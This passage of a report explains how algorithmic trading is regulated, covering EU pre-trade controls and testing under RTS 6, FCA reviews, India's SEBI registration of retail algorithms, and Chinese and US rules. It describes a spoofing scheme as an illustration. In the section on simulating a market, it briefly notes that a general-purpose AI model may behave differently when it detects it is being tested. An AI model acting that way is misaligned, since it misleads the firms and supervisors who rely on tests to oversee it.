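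The regulators based these findings on how the limits were set, the design of the pop-up, staffing and the firm's own audit reports. As with the central charges against Knight, the findings did not depend on how the algorithm made its decisions. The trader's error did not excuse the firm, because its controls should have stopped the order.

### What ESMA found and what it now asks for

In 2024 ESMA and the national authorities jointly reviewed how firms in the European Union used pre-trade controls. The review was a response to the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management. However, firms often applied and governed the controls in different ways, and not always robustly.

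ESMA followed this with detailed guidance in its February 2026 briefing, which interprets RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A limit that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. Traders must also be unable to evade a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance staff. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only after risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorized it.

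A soft block should trigger earlier than a hard one and should require some effort to override, such as re-entering the order's details. Several soft blocks in succession should alert the staff who monitor trading. At Citigroup, having to re-enter the details would have made the trader look again at the number in the units field.

Firms should apply their caps on value and volume both to the original order and to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. They should also keep a running total of the smaller orders sent, so that an execution algorithm stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original order. Knight Capital's router lacked such a check.

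ESMA also expects firms to write down how they chose each limit and to support the choice with quantitative data. They should test the controls before using them, after major changes to the controls' software, and after incidents that suggest a fault. They should also review the settings regularly, using their counts of how often each control triggers.

A supervisor can use these counts without knowing how the algorithm works. If a limit triggers every hour, it may be too tight or the algorithm may be faulty. A limit that never triggers is harder to interpret, because it may be well set or far too loose. Citigroup's $2 billion cap on an order for a single company's shares could have produced a reassuring count of zero for years. The supervisor therefore also needs the firm's written reasons for each limit and some idea of the limits that similar firms use. ESMA's briefing sets no figures,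 so a firm and its supervisor can still disagree about whether a limit is reasonable.

### Orders that pass every limit

Size and price limits do not catch every mistake. If Citigroup's trader had entered the right amount but bought the shares instead of selling them, the $58 million basket would have looked like an ordinary order.

Deliberate abuse can also consist entirely of ordinary orders. Suppose a trader wants to buy 2,000 of the €50 shares from the earlier example at a slightly lower price. He places a genuine order to buy them at €49.98. He then places five more orders, each to sell 10,000 shares at just above €50. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. Someone sells him the 2,000 shares, and he cancels his five sell orders.

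This is spoofing, and it passes all the controls. Every price is within the 5% collar. Each large order is worth about €500,000, well below the €2 million cap, and 10,000 shares is half of what the algorithm often trades. The scheme takes eleven messages, and an honest trader who changed his mind could send the same ones. Insider dealing can be even harder to spot, since it may involve a single order of normal size from someone who knows about a takeover before the public does.

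Tighter limits would not solve this problem. A cap low enough to stop the five sell orders would also stop the firm's normal trading, and the spoofer could place a larger number of smaller orders.

RTS 6 deals with this risk separately in Article 13, which requires a firm to run an automated surveillance system that checks all its orders and trades, including its clients', for signs of manipulation. The system must be able to replay past trading and normally has to produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day. Staff then compare each alert with the firm's other trading, and the firm reports suspicious cases to the authorities. Because surveillance follows the trades, it can help to identify and punish a spoofer but usually cannot prevent the first offence.

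Citigroup's London firm had also breached its duty to monitor trading for market abuse, from November 2015 to January 2018. The FCA fined it £12,553,800 for this in August 2022, three months after the mistaken sale (*Final Notice*, 2022). Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, said that detecting suspicious trading depended on a partnership in which both the regulator and firms used data. A cap on basket size would not have helped detect suspicious orders unless they were also enormous.

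## Testing before use: the MiFID II rules in practice

Order limits act only after an algorithm has produced an order. To catch faults earlier, MiFID II also requires firms to test their algorithms before using them and again after any material change. Firms run most of these tests themselves, and supervisors mainly see the paperwork. Firms carry out conformance tests, however, on the system of the venue or broker they will connect to.

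### A conformance test, step by step

A conformance test checks that a firm's software exchanges messages correctly with another system. RTS 6 requires one when a firm joins a venue, when the venue's systems change materially, and before the firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm. If a firm sends its orders through a broker's system, it tests against that system instead of the venue's.

LSEG's *MIT502* (2024) sets out the procedure at the London Stock Exchange.

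1. The firm gives the exchange the software's name and version number, a brief description, and the gateways, or connection points, it will use. The exchange certifies only that version.
2. On the test system, the firm's staff work through a script of test cases. They record the order numbers and note any result that differs from the expected one. They complete most of the trading cases alone and the rest with an exchange tester.
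3. The tester reviews the log files to see whether the messages had the right effect in the right sequence, whether the connection held throughout, and whether any errors occurred.
4. If nothing needs repeating, the firm signs the report to confirm that its software meets the exchange's specifications. It can then connect the software to the live market.

In one test, the firm sends an order that waits in the exchange's queue and should receive a message with the status "new". It then changes the order and should receive the status "replaced". In another test, the firm places three waiting orders, cuts the connection, logs back in and checks that the exchange has cancelled all three. The firm also practises cancelling all its orders with a single request.

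New software must also handle a refused login. To test this, the exchange suspends the firm's account. The software may try to connect up to three times, at least three seconds apart, before it switches to a backup gateway for up to three more attempts. These limits stop a locked-out program from flooding the exchange with login requests.

In one test case, "Order generated by an algorithm", the firm sends an order with a marker showing that an algorithm produced it. The firm passes if the exchange accepts the order and reports the trade, neither of which shows the tester how the algorithm chose the order.

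The firm must repeat the test if it changes its software in a way that directly affects the connection, if the exchange upgrades its own system, or if the exchange asks. If none of these happens in a year, the firm confirms by e-mail that it has not changed the software. As worded, this would let a firm rewrite its strategy without a new certificate, as long as it kept the same application and the change did not affect the connection. RTS 6 would still require the firm to test conformance before a material update.

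Euronext, which runs exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam, Milan and other cities, varies the test with the size of the change. Under Euronext's *Optiq Derivatives OEG Conformance* (2025), a member with a new in-house system takes the full test, and a member upgrading one takes a partial test. If software is already certified on one Euronext market, a member only fills in a web form to use it on another. If the software fails because of a programming fault, Euronext's analyst ends the session, and the member must fix the fault and book a new session.

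Passing a conformance test shows that the software communicates correctly with the venue, but not that the strategy is safe or lawful. Knight Capital's router would probably have passed on the morning of its loss, since the exchanges accepted its orders and filled them more than 4 million times. A spoofer's software can also pass, because spoofing requires only placing and cancelling orders, and the test checks that the software can do both.

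### Simulating a market

RTS 6 also requires firms to test how an algorithm trades. They must check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working when markets are under stress, and that they can switch it off. They must run these tests on a system separate from the one they trade on. They may use a test system belonging to a venue, broker or vendor, but remain fully responsible for the testing. The only exemption is for algorithms that choose what to buy or sell and leave people to execute the orders by hand.

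The simplest simulation replays recorded market data. The firm feeds old prices and orders into the algorithm, records the orders it would have sent, and compares them with what the designers intended. For example, if an algorithm should never hold more than 20,000 shares, the firm can replay the volatile trading of March 2020 and check that the algorithm stays within that limit.

A replay of recorded market data cannot react to the algorithm. If the algorithm sells 500,000 shares in the replay, the recorded buyers are still there a second later, offering the same price. Real buyers would have lowered their bids, and other programs might have started selling too. An artificial market of simulated traders can react, but only in the ways its builders thought of. In both cases the firm must guess which conditions might cause trouble, and a general-purpose AI model may behave differently if it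 detects that it is being tested.

### A limited launch and a yearly stress test

RTS 6 therefore requires firms to launch algorithms cautiously. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of venues it uses. The firm should also watch it more closely than usual, even if it has already traded successfully elsewhere.

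A limited launch exposes the algorithm to a market that reacts to its orders. However, a launch with 100-share orders in a calm month shows little about how the market would react to an order for 100,000 shares or how the algorithm would behave in a crash.

Once a year the firm must also stress test its systems. It checks that they can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest volume of trading in that period. The test also covers the firm's safety controls, including the kill function. ESMA acknowledges that the trading part is harder to test, because it involves the whole cycle from generating an order to processing the completed trade, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

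If a firm's busiest day in the past six months produced 40 million messages, it must show that it can handle 80 million. If the peak falls to 25 million over the next six months, the required level falls to 50 million, although the market may be no less likely to become busy again. For trading venues, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires capacity for twice the highest number of messages per second in the previous five years.

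The stress test measures whether the computers keep up. A system could pass while running an algorithm that sells into every fall in price.

### What the venue checks

RTS 7 gives venues different roles in the two main kinds of test. For conformance tests, a venue must provide the system, require its members to use it, and report the results. For tests against disorderly trading, the venue must offer a simulated market or dummy securities that members can trade for practice, but members may test elsewhere. Members must certify that they have tested each algorithm and explain how. The venue does not have to judge whether the method was adequate or look at the outcome.

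The certificate can be very short. In the template from TP ICAP (2023), which runs trading venues, a member lists its algorithms and certifies that it tests and monitors them to prevent disorderly trading. At the German derivatives exchange Eurex, members register algorithms in a file with one field to mark that they have tested a new or substantially updated algorithm and another to name the test environment. Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange is stricter about where the test takes place. Under its *Registration Test Algorithms*, members have since January 2026 had to test new algorithms in the exchange's own environment before first use. They then report the result in a table with columns for the member, the algorithm and whether it has been tested.

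Venues also offer more demanding exercises. Deutsche Börse Group's *T7 Release 15.0 Participant Simulation Guide* describes a simulation of stressed market conditions, which the exchange runs only on request.

A signed certificate makes it harder for a firm to claim later that testing was someone else's job, and a false certificate gives the venue a reason to act. But a certificate is poor evidence that the testing was good. To judge the tests, a venue would need to know what each strategy was for and which conditions might make it malfunction, and members would be reluctant to share that with an exchange that also serves their competitors.

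Venues must also assess once a year whether their members comply with the conditions of access, concentrating on the members that pose the most risk. They can ask a member about its controls, suspend its access or cancel its waiting orders. These powers mostly let a venue respond to what a member has done, while the firm and its supervisor remain responsible for the quality of the testing.

### The yearly self-assessment

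The validation report is the main document a supervisor can ask for. RTS 6 requires a firm to review all its trading algorithms, strategies and systems every year, along with its procedures for approving them and its business continuity plans. Risk management staff write the report, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. The firm must correct any deficiencies identified in the report.

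ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm considers itself compliant with each one. This makes omissions easy to spot and puts the firm's judgment on record. If an algorithm later causes trouble, the supervisor can compare what the managers approved with what happened.

A firm that assesses its own work can overlook a danger, as Knight Capital did in its assessment. Having risk staff and auditors examine the traders' work helps if they know enough to challenge it.

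### The FCA's review of ten firms

In its August 2025 review, the FCA looked at ten firms of different sizes. It checked their documents to see whether each firm had covered every part of RTS 6 and what evidence it had for its conclusions, then examined particular areas more closely.

The self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review, and most firms understood the rules better. However, some had left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff. Some had also been slow to fix faults they had found themselves.

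Most firms carried out the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the venue asked for. Others had not clearly defined when a test was necessary, which sometimes led to poor records. Firms also told the FCA that procedures varied considerably between venues.

The quality of simulation testing varied more. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, others replayed past crises, and others did both. The better firms chose turbulent periods and added new ones soon after they occurred. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms, but it did not accept them as a substitute for testing.

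Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulations, and the FCA found that some of these firms did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. This leaves a gap in testing, because a supplier can test its product in general but may not know a particular firm's positions, limits or other algorithms.

Most inventories of algorithms were complete, and some listed each algorithm's risk limits. A few did not name the people authorised to operate each algorithm, which matters when someone has to stop one quickly and explain what it was doing.

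Compliance staff at some firms questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others, they knew too little about the technology to do this. Some were less involved in important decisions about algorithms or did not understand the firm's order controls well. Such a firm can meet the rule that compliance staff must be in contact with technical experts and still have nobody outside the trading team able to challenge the developers.

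The most serious gap was in testing for conduct. Some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and relied on surveillance systems to detect market abuse after it had traded. An algorithm whose orders misled other traders could pass the operational tests at such a firm, and nobody would check its conduct until after it had traded, when those traders may already have lost money. The FCA wants firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing. They could, for example, run their surveillance systems on the orders from a simulation, which would reveal some suspicious patterns before the algorithm traded.

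In its published findings, the FCA refers to "some" and "many" firms without giving numbers or names, so outsiders cannot tell how common each fault was. The FCA also relied heavily on firms' own documents. Reviewing documents is a good way to find a missing policy, but a less reliable way to find a test that is well documented but checks the wrong thing.

The 2018 review had already raised two of the weaknesses, calling for better records of development and testing and more attention to conduct risks. In 2025, the FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and required formal assurances from two. Those measures, seven years after the first review, suggest that the FCA expects gradual improvement and uses its stronger powers sparingly.

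### When a change is material

Much of the system depends on what counts as a material change. A designated person must review any such change before the firm makes it. Before substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must also test it again and obtain approval. It must tell compliance staff, risk managers and the traders in charge of the algorithm about changes to how its systems function. Without such testing, a fault can go unnoticed, as at Knight Capital, which moved the counter that controlled when Power Peg stopped, did not test the result, and discovered the fault seven years later.

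RTS 6 does not define a material change. ESMA's briefing describes it as one that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. Examples include new rules for setting prices, a different way of splitting orders, a move to another market, changed risk limits, a new data supplier, and retraining a machine-learning component.

A firm has a reason to interpret "material change" narrowly, because each material change takes time and money. Most of the ten firms in the FCA's review had a clear written definition. Some firms also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. Others required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, which reduces the incentive to classify a change as minor.

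### Models that keep learning

The rules are written for firms that test an algorithm, approve it and then use it until the next change. A model that retrains every night fits this pattern poorly. If each retraining counts as a material change, the firm must repeat its tests and approvals every day, but if none does, the model may gradually become something nobody has tested. In *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes advises firms to assess the cumulative effect of their changes.

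Suppose a firm treats a change as material if it alters an algorithm's trading volume by more than 5%. The algorithm's model retrains nightly, and its volume grows by 1% each day. No single night's change reaches the threshold, but after 60 trading days the algorithm trades about 82% more than the version the firm tested.

The firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested. The difference then passes 5% on the fifth day. The firm can run both versions on the same recorded market data and measure how their orders differ, without having to interpret the values inside the model.

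This method still depends on choosing the right measurements. A model might trade the same amount as before but cancel far more of its orders, or it might behave very differently only in a crash. A firm that measures only volume would miss both changes.

A model that learns while it trades is even harder to test, because there may be no separate version to test before it sends its next order. The firm could test how the model learns under many conditions and set fixed limits on how far its behaviour may change before someone reviews it. The firm would then be approving a range of behaviour, and the person who signed off would be accountable for that range. RTS 6 does not rule this out, but it gives no guidance on how wide the range may be.

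### Changes made by a supplier

When a firm uses an outside supplier's model, it may not know that the model has changed. Suppose the firm pays for access to a general-purpose AI model that scores company news, and its own algorithm buys or sells according to the score. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the same headline may produce a different order. Because the firm's own code is unchanged, its change log would have no record of the update, and the firm could truthfully confirm to an exchange that it had not altered its software.

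ESMA's examples of material changes include replacing an outside supplier, which a firm would probably notice. An update from the same supplier can change the algorithm's behaviour just as much, so it also fits ESMA's general description of a material change. To test the update before it takes effect, the firm needs advance notice and the right to keep using the old version until testing is finished.

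A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm has to secure rights to information about it by contract. ESMA expects outsourcing agreements to let the firm see how the algorithm is performing and review its data, test documents and records. If the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself because the supplier controls the system, the supplier can promise in the contract to meet it, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator. A small trading firm may find it hard to obtain such terms from a large technology company. If it cannot, it has to either do without the product or take responsibility for a system it does not control.

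Responsibility is less clear when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and therefore responsible for complying with RTS 6. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice. The executing firm can limit the orders it receives, but it may be unable to test the program that produced them.

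### Does ESMA now require explanations?

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA relies on existing duties. It asks national supervisors to assess how firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment. It bases its call for explainable algorithms on the requirement that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

ESMA's call for explanations could be a departure from overseeing algorithms by their behaviour, depending on what counts as an explanation. A compliance officer can know what data a neural network uses, what its developers trained it to predict, how its output becomes an order and which limits apply. The officer can have this general understanding without knowing why the network produced a sell order at 10:42 on a particular morning. If ESMA wants explanations of individual decisions, they would be hard to get from many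 current systems. CMS similarly notes that many AI tools may not be explainable.

The less demanding reading fits the rest of the briefing better. ESMA says that a trading strategy must result in observable behaviour and that firms must be able to test it. It knows that firms already use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, and it tells them to consider the risks when setting order limits rather than to stop. On this reading, firms must be able to describe their systems and control what they do, and supervisors can continue to judge them mainly by tests, limits and records.

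Supervisors have good reason to ask firms for explanations as well as tests. A test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, and understanding the model can suggest more of them. For example, a firm that knows its model depends heavily on one source of data can test what happens when that source fails. But a firm's explanation of a complex model may be plausible and wrong, and supervisors have no way to check it that is as simple as having a test repeated.

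The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, the permitted category with the strictest duties, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to review every year. ESMA's briefing is not binding. A supervisor who wanted to act against a firm because nobody could explain its model would therefore have to base the case on RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms and the firm to have sufficient knowledge of any software it buys.

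## Registering algorithms: India's rules for retail traders

European firms test their own algorithms and send the venue a certificate, but in India the exchange must approve each algorithm that a broker offers to customers, and it issues an ID that the algorithm's orders must carry. SEBI's February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, set out how this works for retail traders, individuals trading with their own money. After two postponements, the rules became mandatory for all brokers on 1 April 2026.

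Institutions in India could already trade through algorithms using direct market access. The only recognised route for individuals was to rent space for a computer on the exchange's premises, according to *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), an article by Zerodha, one of the country's largest brokers. Some individuals automated their trades anyway, using spreadsheet macros, scripts that operated a broker's website and, more recently, application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send orders straight to the broker's system. Businesses also sold ready-made strategies to traders without any regulator's supervision.

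### Who registers what

The duties depend on who wrote the algorithm and how fast it sends orders. SEBI calls companies that supply algorithms to brokers' customers "algo providers" and individuals who program their own algorithms "tech-savvy" investors.

| Algorithm | Registration with the exchange | Where it runs | Label on its orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the customer, up to 10 orders a second | None | Customer's own system | Standard tag |
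| Written by the customer, more than 10 orders a second | Through the broker | Customer's own system | Exchange-issued ID |
| Supplied by a provider, logic open to users | Always | Broker's server | Exchange-issued ID |
| Supplied by a provider, logic hidden from users | Always, and the provider must be a research analyst | Broker's server | Exchange-issued ID |

Customers may use their own registered algorithms only for themselves, their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Zerodha concluded that online marketplaces where traders shared strategies could not continue.

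SEBI let a brokers' industry body, working under the exchanges, set the threshold. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), the country's largest exchange, published it in May 2025. According to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, the threshold is 10 orders a second on each exchange. Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025) explains that it also applies separately to each market segment, such as shares or derivatives. The broker must count orders as they arrive and reject any above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm.

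Ten orders a second is fast for a person but slow for a professional trading firm. Zerodha read the rules as based on the assumption that most individuals automate their trading for convenience, without complex or very fast strategies. But the threshold measures only speed, so a program could send 10 orders a second for six hours, or 216,000 orders, without registration. The spoofer in the earlier example could send his eleven messages within two seconds and stay under the threshold. A customer with accounts at three brokers might send 30 orders a second, because each broker can count only the orders it receives. Someone at the exchange would have to add up the orders from all three brokers to notice.

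Under NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), every order a customer sends through an API counts as algorithmic, whatever its speed. This is simpler to apply than the European test, which depends on which parts of an order a program sets. Orders from an unregistered program carry a standard tag, which shows the exchange that they are automated but not which program produced them.

NSE also bars algorithms from sending market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Every algorithmic order must therefore include a price limit, though a faulty program can still set a bad limit.

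### The broker answers for the provider

SEBI does not regulate algo providers directly. It treats the broker as the principal and the provider as its agent, so the broker is answerable for what the provider does through the broker's API. The broker may work only with exchange-approved providers and must vet each one itself before taking it on. It must also monitor its APIs for prohibited activity and handle all complaints. Zerodha expected this to keep brokers away from unscrupulous providers, because any breach would be traced to the broker.

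India's form of gatekeeper liability goes further than the American market access rule because it makes the broker responsible for the company that supplied the program as well as for the controls on the program's orders.

SEBI also lets the broker and the provider share subscription fees and trading commissions if the customer can see all the charges, but tells the broker to make sure that no conflict of interest results. This seemed self-contradictory to Zerodha. A broker that earns a commission on every trade gains from a strategy that trades often, even if the customer loses money.

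A provider's algorithm must run on the broker's own server so that the broker controls the risk checks. Customers who write their own algorithms run them elsewhere, and the broker accepts their orders only from a static IP (a fixed internet address) that it has approved. They may change the address at most once a calendar week and share it only within a family. Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules* notes that they may also keep a backup address. The broker must also use two-factor authentication and log every customer out of the API daily.

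Zerodha explained that the fixed address is meant to stop unlicensed money managers, who collect customers' passwords and place orders for many people at once. The broker would immediately see orders for fifty unrelated accounts coming from one address, even without knowing anything about the strategy.

NSE excuses customers who use their own algorithms from the monthly mock trading sessions that brokers and providers must join. Its reason is that the broker runs the risk controls and the customer bears the profit or loss. This reason is incomplete, because a faulty program can also harm other traders.

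### Hidden strategies and the research analyst

SEBI classifies an algorithm as white-box if its users can see, understand and reproduce its logic, and as black-box if they cannot see or reproduce it. One example of a white-box algorithm is a rule to buy when a share's 10-day average price rises above its 20-day average.

The class depends on what the customer can know, so even the simple rule about averages is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. Partial disclosure is harder to classify. A reader of Zerodha's article asked about a strategy whose provider discloses the moving-average rule but not the stop-loss, the point at which the strategy sells to limit a loss. Users could not reproduce its trades, so the black-box class seems to fit better, but SEBI's definitions do not address this case.

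A neural network would also be unlikely to qualify as a white box, because SEBI's definition requires that users understand the algorithm's decisions. Even if the provider published every number in the network, so that anyone could run a copy, users would still not understand how it decides.

A black-box provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst, the category for people and firms that publish research and recommendations on securities. It must keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that it has done so. If an algorithm's logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

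SEBI therefore supervises black-box providers as analysts. NSE has also made it hard for analysts to use their licences to cover other people's programs. An analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm must become an approved provider, and a provider cannot host other analysts' black-box algorithms.

Licensing partly substitutes for inspection. If there is a problem, SEBI can take away a named provider's licence and ask for its report without reading any code. But the circular only requires the provider to keep the report, not to send it to the exchange or show it to customers. It also doesn't require anyone independent to compare the report with the program. A report could describe a cautious strategy while the program took large risks, and nobody might notice until customers had lost money.

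In addition to the licence, SEBI requires exchanges to test every algorithm in simulation and monitor its orders. These checks might reveal that a supposedly cautious program trades recklessly, if the simulated conditions trigger that behaviour.

The report is harder to write for a learned model, whose logic the analyst may understand no better than the customers do. The rule on changes is also stricter than the European one because it has no exception for minor changes to the logic. If retraining counts as a change in logic, a model retrained every trading day would need about 250 registrations a year.

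Registering each modification as a new algorithm delays its use, even for ordinary programs, as CFA Society India pointed out on behalf of investment professionals in *CFA Soceity India comments on the consulting paper Participation of retail investors* (2025). The delay gives providers the same reason European firms have to play down their changes. SEBI tried to reduce delays by telling exchanges to fast-track the registration of certain types of algorithm, such as those that only execute orders.

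### From application to a labelled order

In *Algo Provider*, a notice dated 24 December 2025, NSE provisionally approved Stratzy Fintech, a Mumbai company, to supply black-box algorithms, whose strategies are hidden. A month earlier, it had provisionally approved AlgoBulls Technologies to supply white-box ones.

The company registers as a research analyst, writes its report on the strategy and applies to the exchange for approval as a provider. NSE considers the company's background, infrastructure and systems, among other things. The company must also declare, on its own letterhead, any cyber or technical incidents from the previous three years, but no auditor has to confirm the declaration.

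A broker then does its own checks on the company. The exchange tests and registers the strategy and gives it an ID, which stays the same if other brokers offer the strategy later. The company installs the program on the broker's server, and customers can subscribe.

The strategy generates an order to buy 100 shares in a bank for one of these customers, at no more than ₹1,000 each. The broker's system checks the order against its risk limits and adds the labels set out in NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025). The first twelve digits of one field show the order's route. Twelve fours mean it came through the retail API, and twelve ones mean someone typed it into the broker's website. The thirteenth digit shows the type of order, here 0 for an ordinary algorithmic order. The algorithm's ID goes in a separate field.

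The exchange compares the two fields before accepting the order. Under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), it rejects an order whose thirteenth digit marks it as algorithmic if the ID field contains only a zero, and an order marked as non-algorithmic if the ID field contains anything else.

This check catches missing and contradictory labels, but it would miss an order that carried another algorithm's ID, or an automated order that a broker had labelled as manual and sent without an ID. To find those, the exchange has to inspect brokers' systems. SEBI requires the exchange to check that brokers can tell algorithmic orders from others.

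If a fault makes the strategy buy the same shares over and over, the exchange can use its kill switch on all orders with that ID. SEBI describes the kill switch as the last level of defence, which should halt trading automatically under preset conditions. Because the ID is the same at every broker, the exchange can stop the strategy everywhere at once without affecting the brokers' other customers. Unregistered algorithms carry a standard tag that doesn't single out one algorithm, so the exchange or the broker would have to block the customer to stop one.

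### What an ID achieves

An ID is most useful when many people run the same program. Suppose 3,000 customers at twelve brokers subscribe to the bank strategy, and it buys 100 shares for each of them within a few minutes. Each order looks like one person's modest purchase, but grouping the orders by ID shows that a single program bought 300,000 shares. If about a million of the bank's shares trade on a normal day, that is about 30% of a day's volume.

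Exchanges also need algorithmic orders to be labelled so that they can charge for behaviour they want to discourage. Indian exchanges penalise brokers whose algorithms send many orders for each trade they make, and SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) changed the terms of these penalties, effective 6 April 2026.

An ID helps an investigator collect all of an algorithm's orders and look for signs of spoofing. It gives no information about intent, so someone still has to show what the pattern of orders means.

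The ID also becomes misleading if it stays the same after the program changes. An investigator might combine orders from a low-risk version and a high-risk one and get an average that describes neither. SEBI requires the exchange to approve changes to a registered algorithm, but the exchange may not learn of a change unless the broker or provider reports it.

A broker that hosts the program could check for changes without reading the strategy. It could regularly calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the program's files change, and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This check would not detect changes to an outside AI model that the program uses.

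### Labels in Germany, reports in China and licences in the United States

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 made exchanges require their members to label algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm behind each one. MiFID II extended labelling across the EU through the algorithm IDs in each venue's order records. The trading firm assigns these IDs without the exchange's approval, but it must give each set of code or strategy its own ID and use that ID consistently. If ten firms rent the same algorithm from one vendor, it can therefore appear under ten IDs, and a supervisor would need information from the firms to connect them. India's ID avoids this problem but requires an approval process.

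Since October 2024, China Securities Regulatory Commission rules have required investors to report on their trading accounts before they start algorithmic trading ("programme trading" in the rules). A broker's customers report to the broker, which checks the information and passes it to the exchange. The report covers the account, the size and source of the money in it, the type of strategy, the maximum rate of orders and the software.

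Chinese exchanges class trading as high-frequency if an account sends at least 300 orders and cancellations a second or 20,000 a day. High-frequency traders must report more, including the results of system tests, and may pay higher fees. The daily figure covers slower programs that would stay below India's threshold, since a program sending two orders a second reaches 20,000 in less than three hours. However, one account may run several algorithms, and a report on the account does not show which one sent a particular order.

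FINRA registers people rather than algorithms. Since January 2017, it has required staff at American brokers to register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or for supervising that work from day to day. The exam tests knowledge of trading and its rules, so passing it does not show that a particular program is safe. But registered developers cannot easily claim that they didn't know the rules on manipulation, and FINRA can bar them from the industry. The requirement covers people who work for FINRA's member firms, so it usually doesn't apply to a programmer at an outside software company. India's rule on research analysts covers outside companies, but only those that sell hidden strategies.

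### Compliance since April 2026

In September 2025, SEBI (2025) reported that most brokers needed more time to change their systems and set a series of deadlines. A broker had to apply to register a retail product and at least one strategy by the end of October, complete its first registrations by the end of November, and join a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. From 5 January, brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for API trading.

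There is still little public evidence about how the rules have affected markets or customers' losses. Most of what is known about compliance comes from NSE's warnings to brokers, which show the kinds of problem the exchange has found or expects but not how common they are.

On 20 November 2026 NSE warned about brokers wrongly treating customers as tech-savvy. It told brokers and providers not to give static IP access to customers who do not write their own algorithms. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that a tech-savvy customer must sign an undertaking confirming their eligibility. The customer also gives up the right to use the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic.

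A provider's algorithm falsely classified as the customer's own could therefore avoid much of the system. It could run outside the broker's server and, if it was slow enough, without registration or an ID of its own. The customer would have signed away a way to complain about a program they had not written and perhaps could not read. AI models that write code on request make the category harder to police. NSE reserves it for investors who develop algorithms using programming knowledge, and it is unclear whether that includes someone who asks an AI model for a trading program and runs the result.

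The fines are small. A broker that fails to obtain the undertaking may be fined ₹5,000 per customer, up to ₹100,000, or roughly $1,100. That cap applies to a first violation, according to Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026), a report in Gujarati. A broker reaches the cap with 20 customers, so one with 1,000 customers and no undertakings would pay ₹100 for each, a little over a dollar. Because the fine is for the missing document, a broker could also avoid it by having ineligible customers sign. NSE would then have to rely on its other powers.

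NSE has also found weaknesses in some of the broader controls the system depends on. Business Standard's *NSE flags broker lapses in margin trading, client funds and cybersecurity* (2026) reports its inspection findings for October 2025 to March 2026, the six months before the rules became mandatory. Some brokers had not monitored their customers' trading, and some had not enabled two-factor authentication on important systems. Some authorised persons, who deal with customers on a broker's behalf, had taken customers' passwords and traded for them. The findings cover brokers' business in general, so they do not show how often these failures involved algorithms.

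Brokers must separately report to the exchange the AI and machine-learning systems they offer or use. NSE's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026) asked for details up to the end of March. SEBI is preparing guidelines on AI in the securities markets, and Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that the plans have raised the question of who should be accountable when an automated recommendation goes wrong.

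## The US futures regulator's abandoned plan to collect source code

In 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule for the American futures markets that was more intrusive than India's registration of algorithms. Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep their source code (the instructions their programmers wrote) and show it to the agency on request, without a subpoena. The CFTC narrowed the plan in 2016 after strong opposition and withdrew it in 2020.

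### The 2015 proposal

Algorithms took part in more than 60% of the futures trading that CFTC staff examined for the two years to October 2014. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT, proposed many duties for firms that used algorithms, including order limits, testing, live monitoring and staff training. Firms would also have to maintain a "source code repository", with copies of all the code they used in live trading and a record of who made each material change, when and why.

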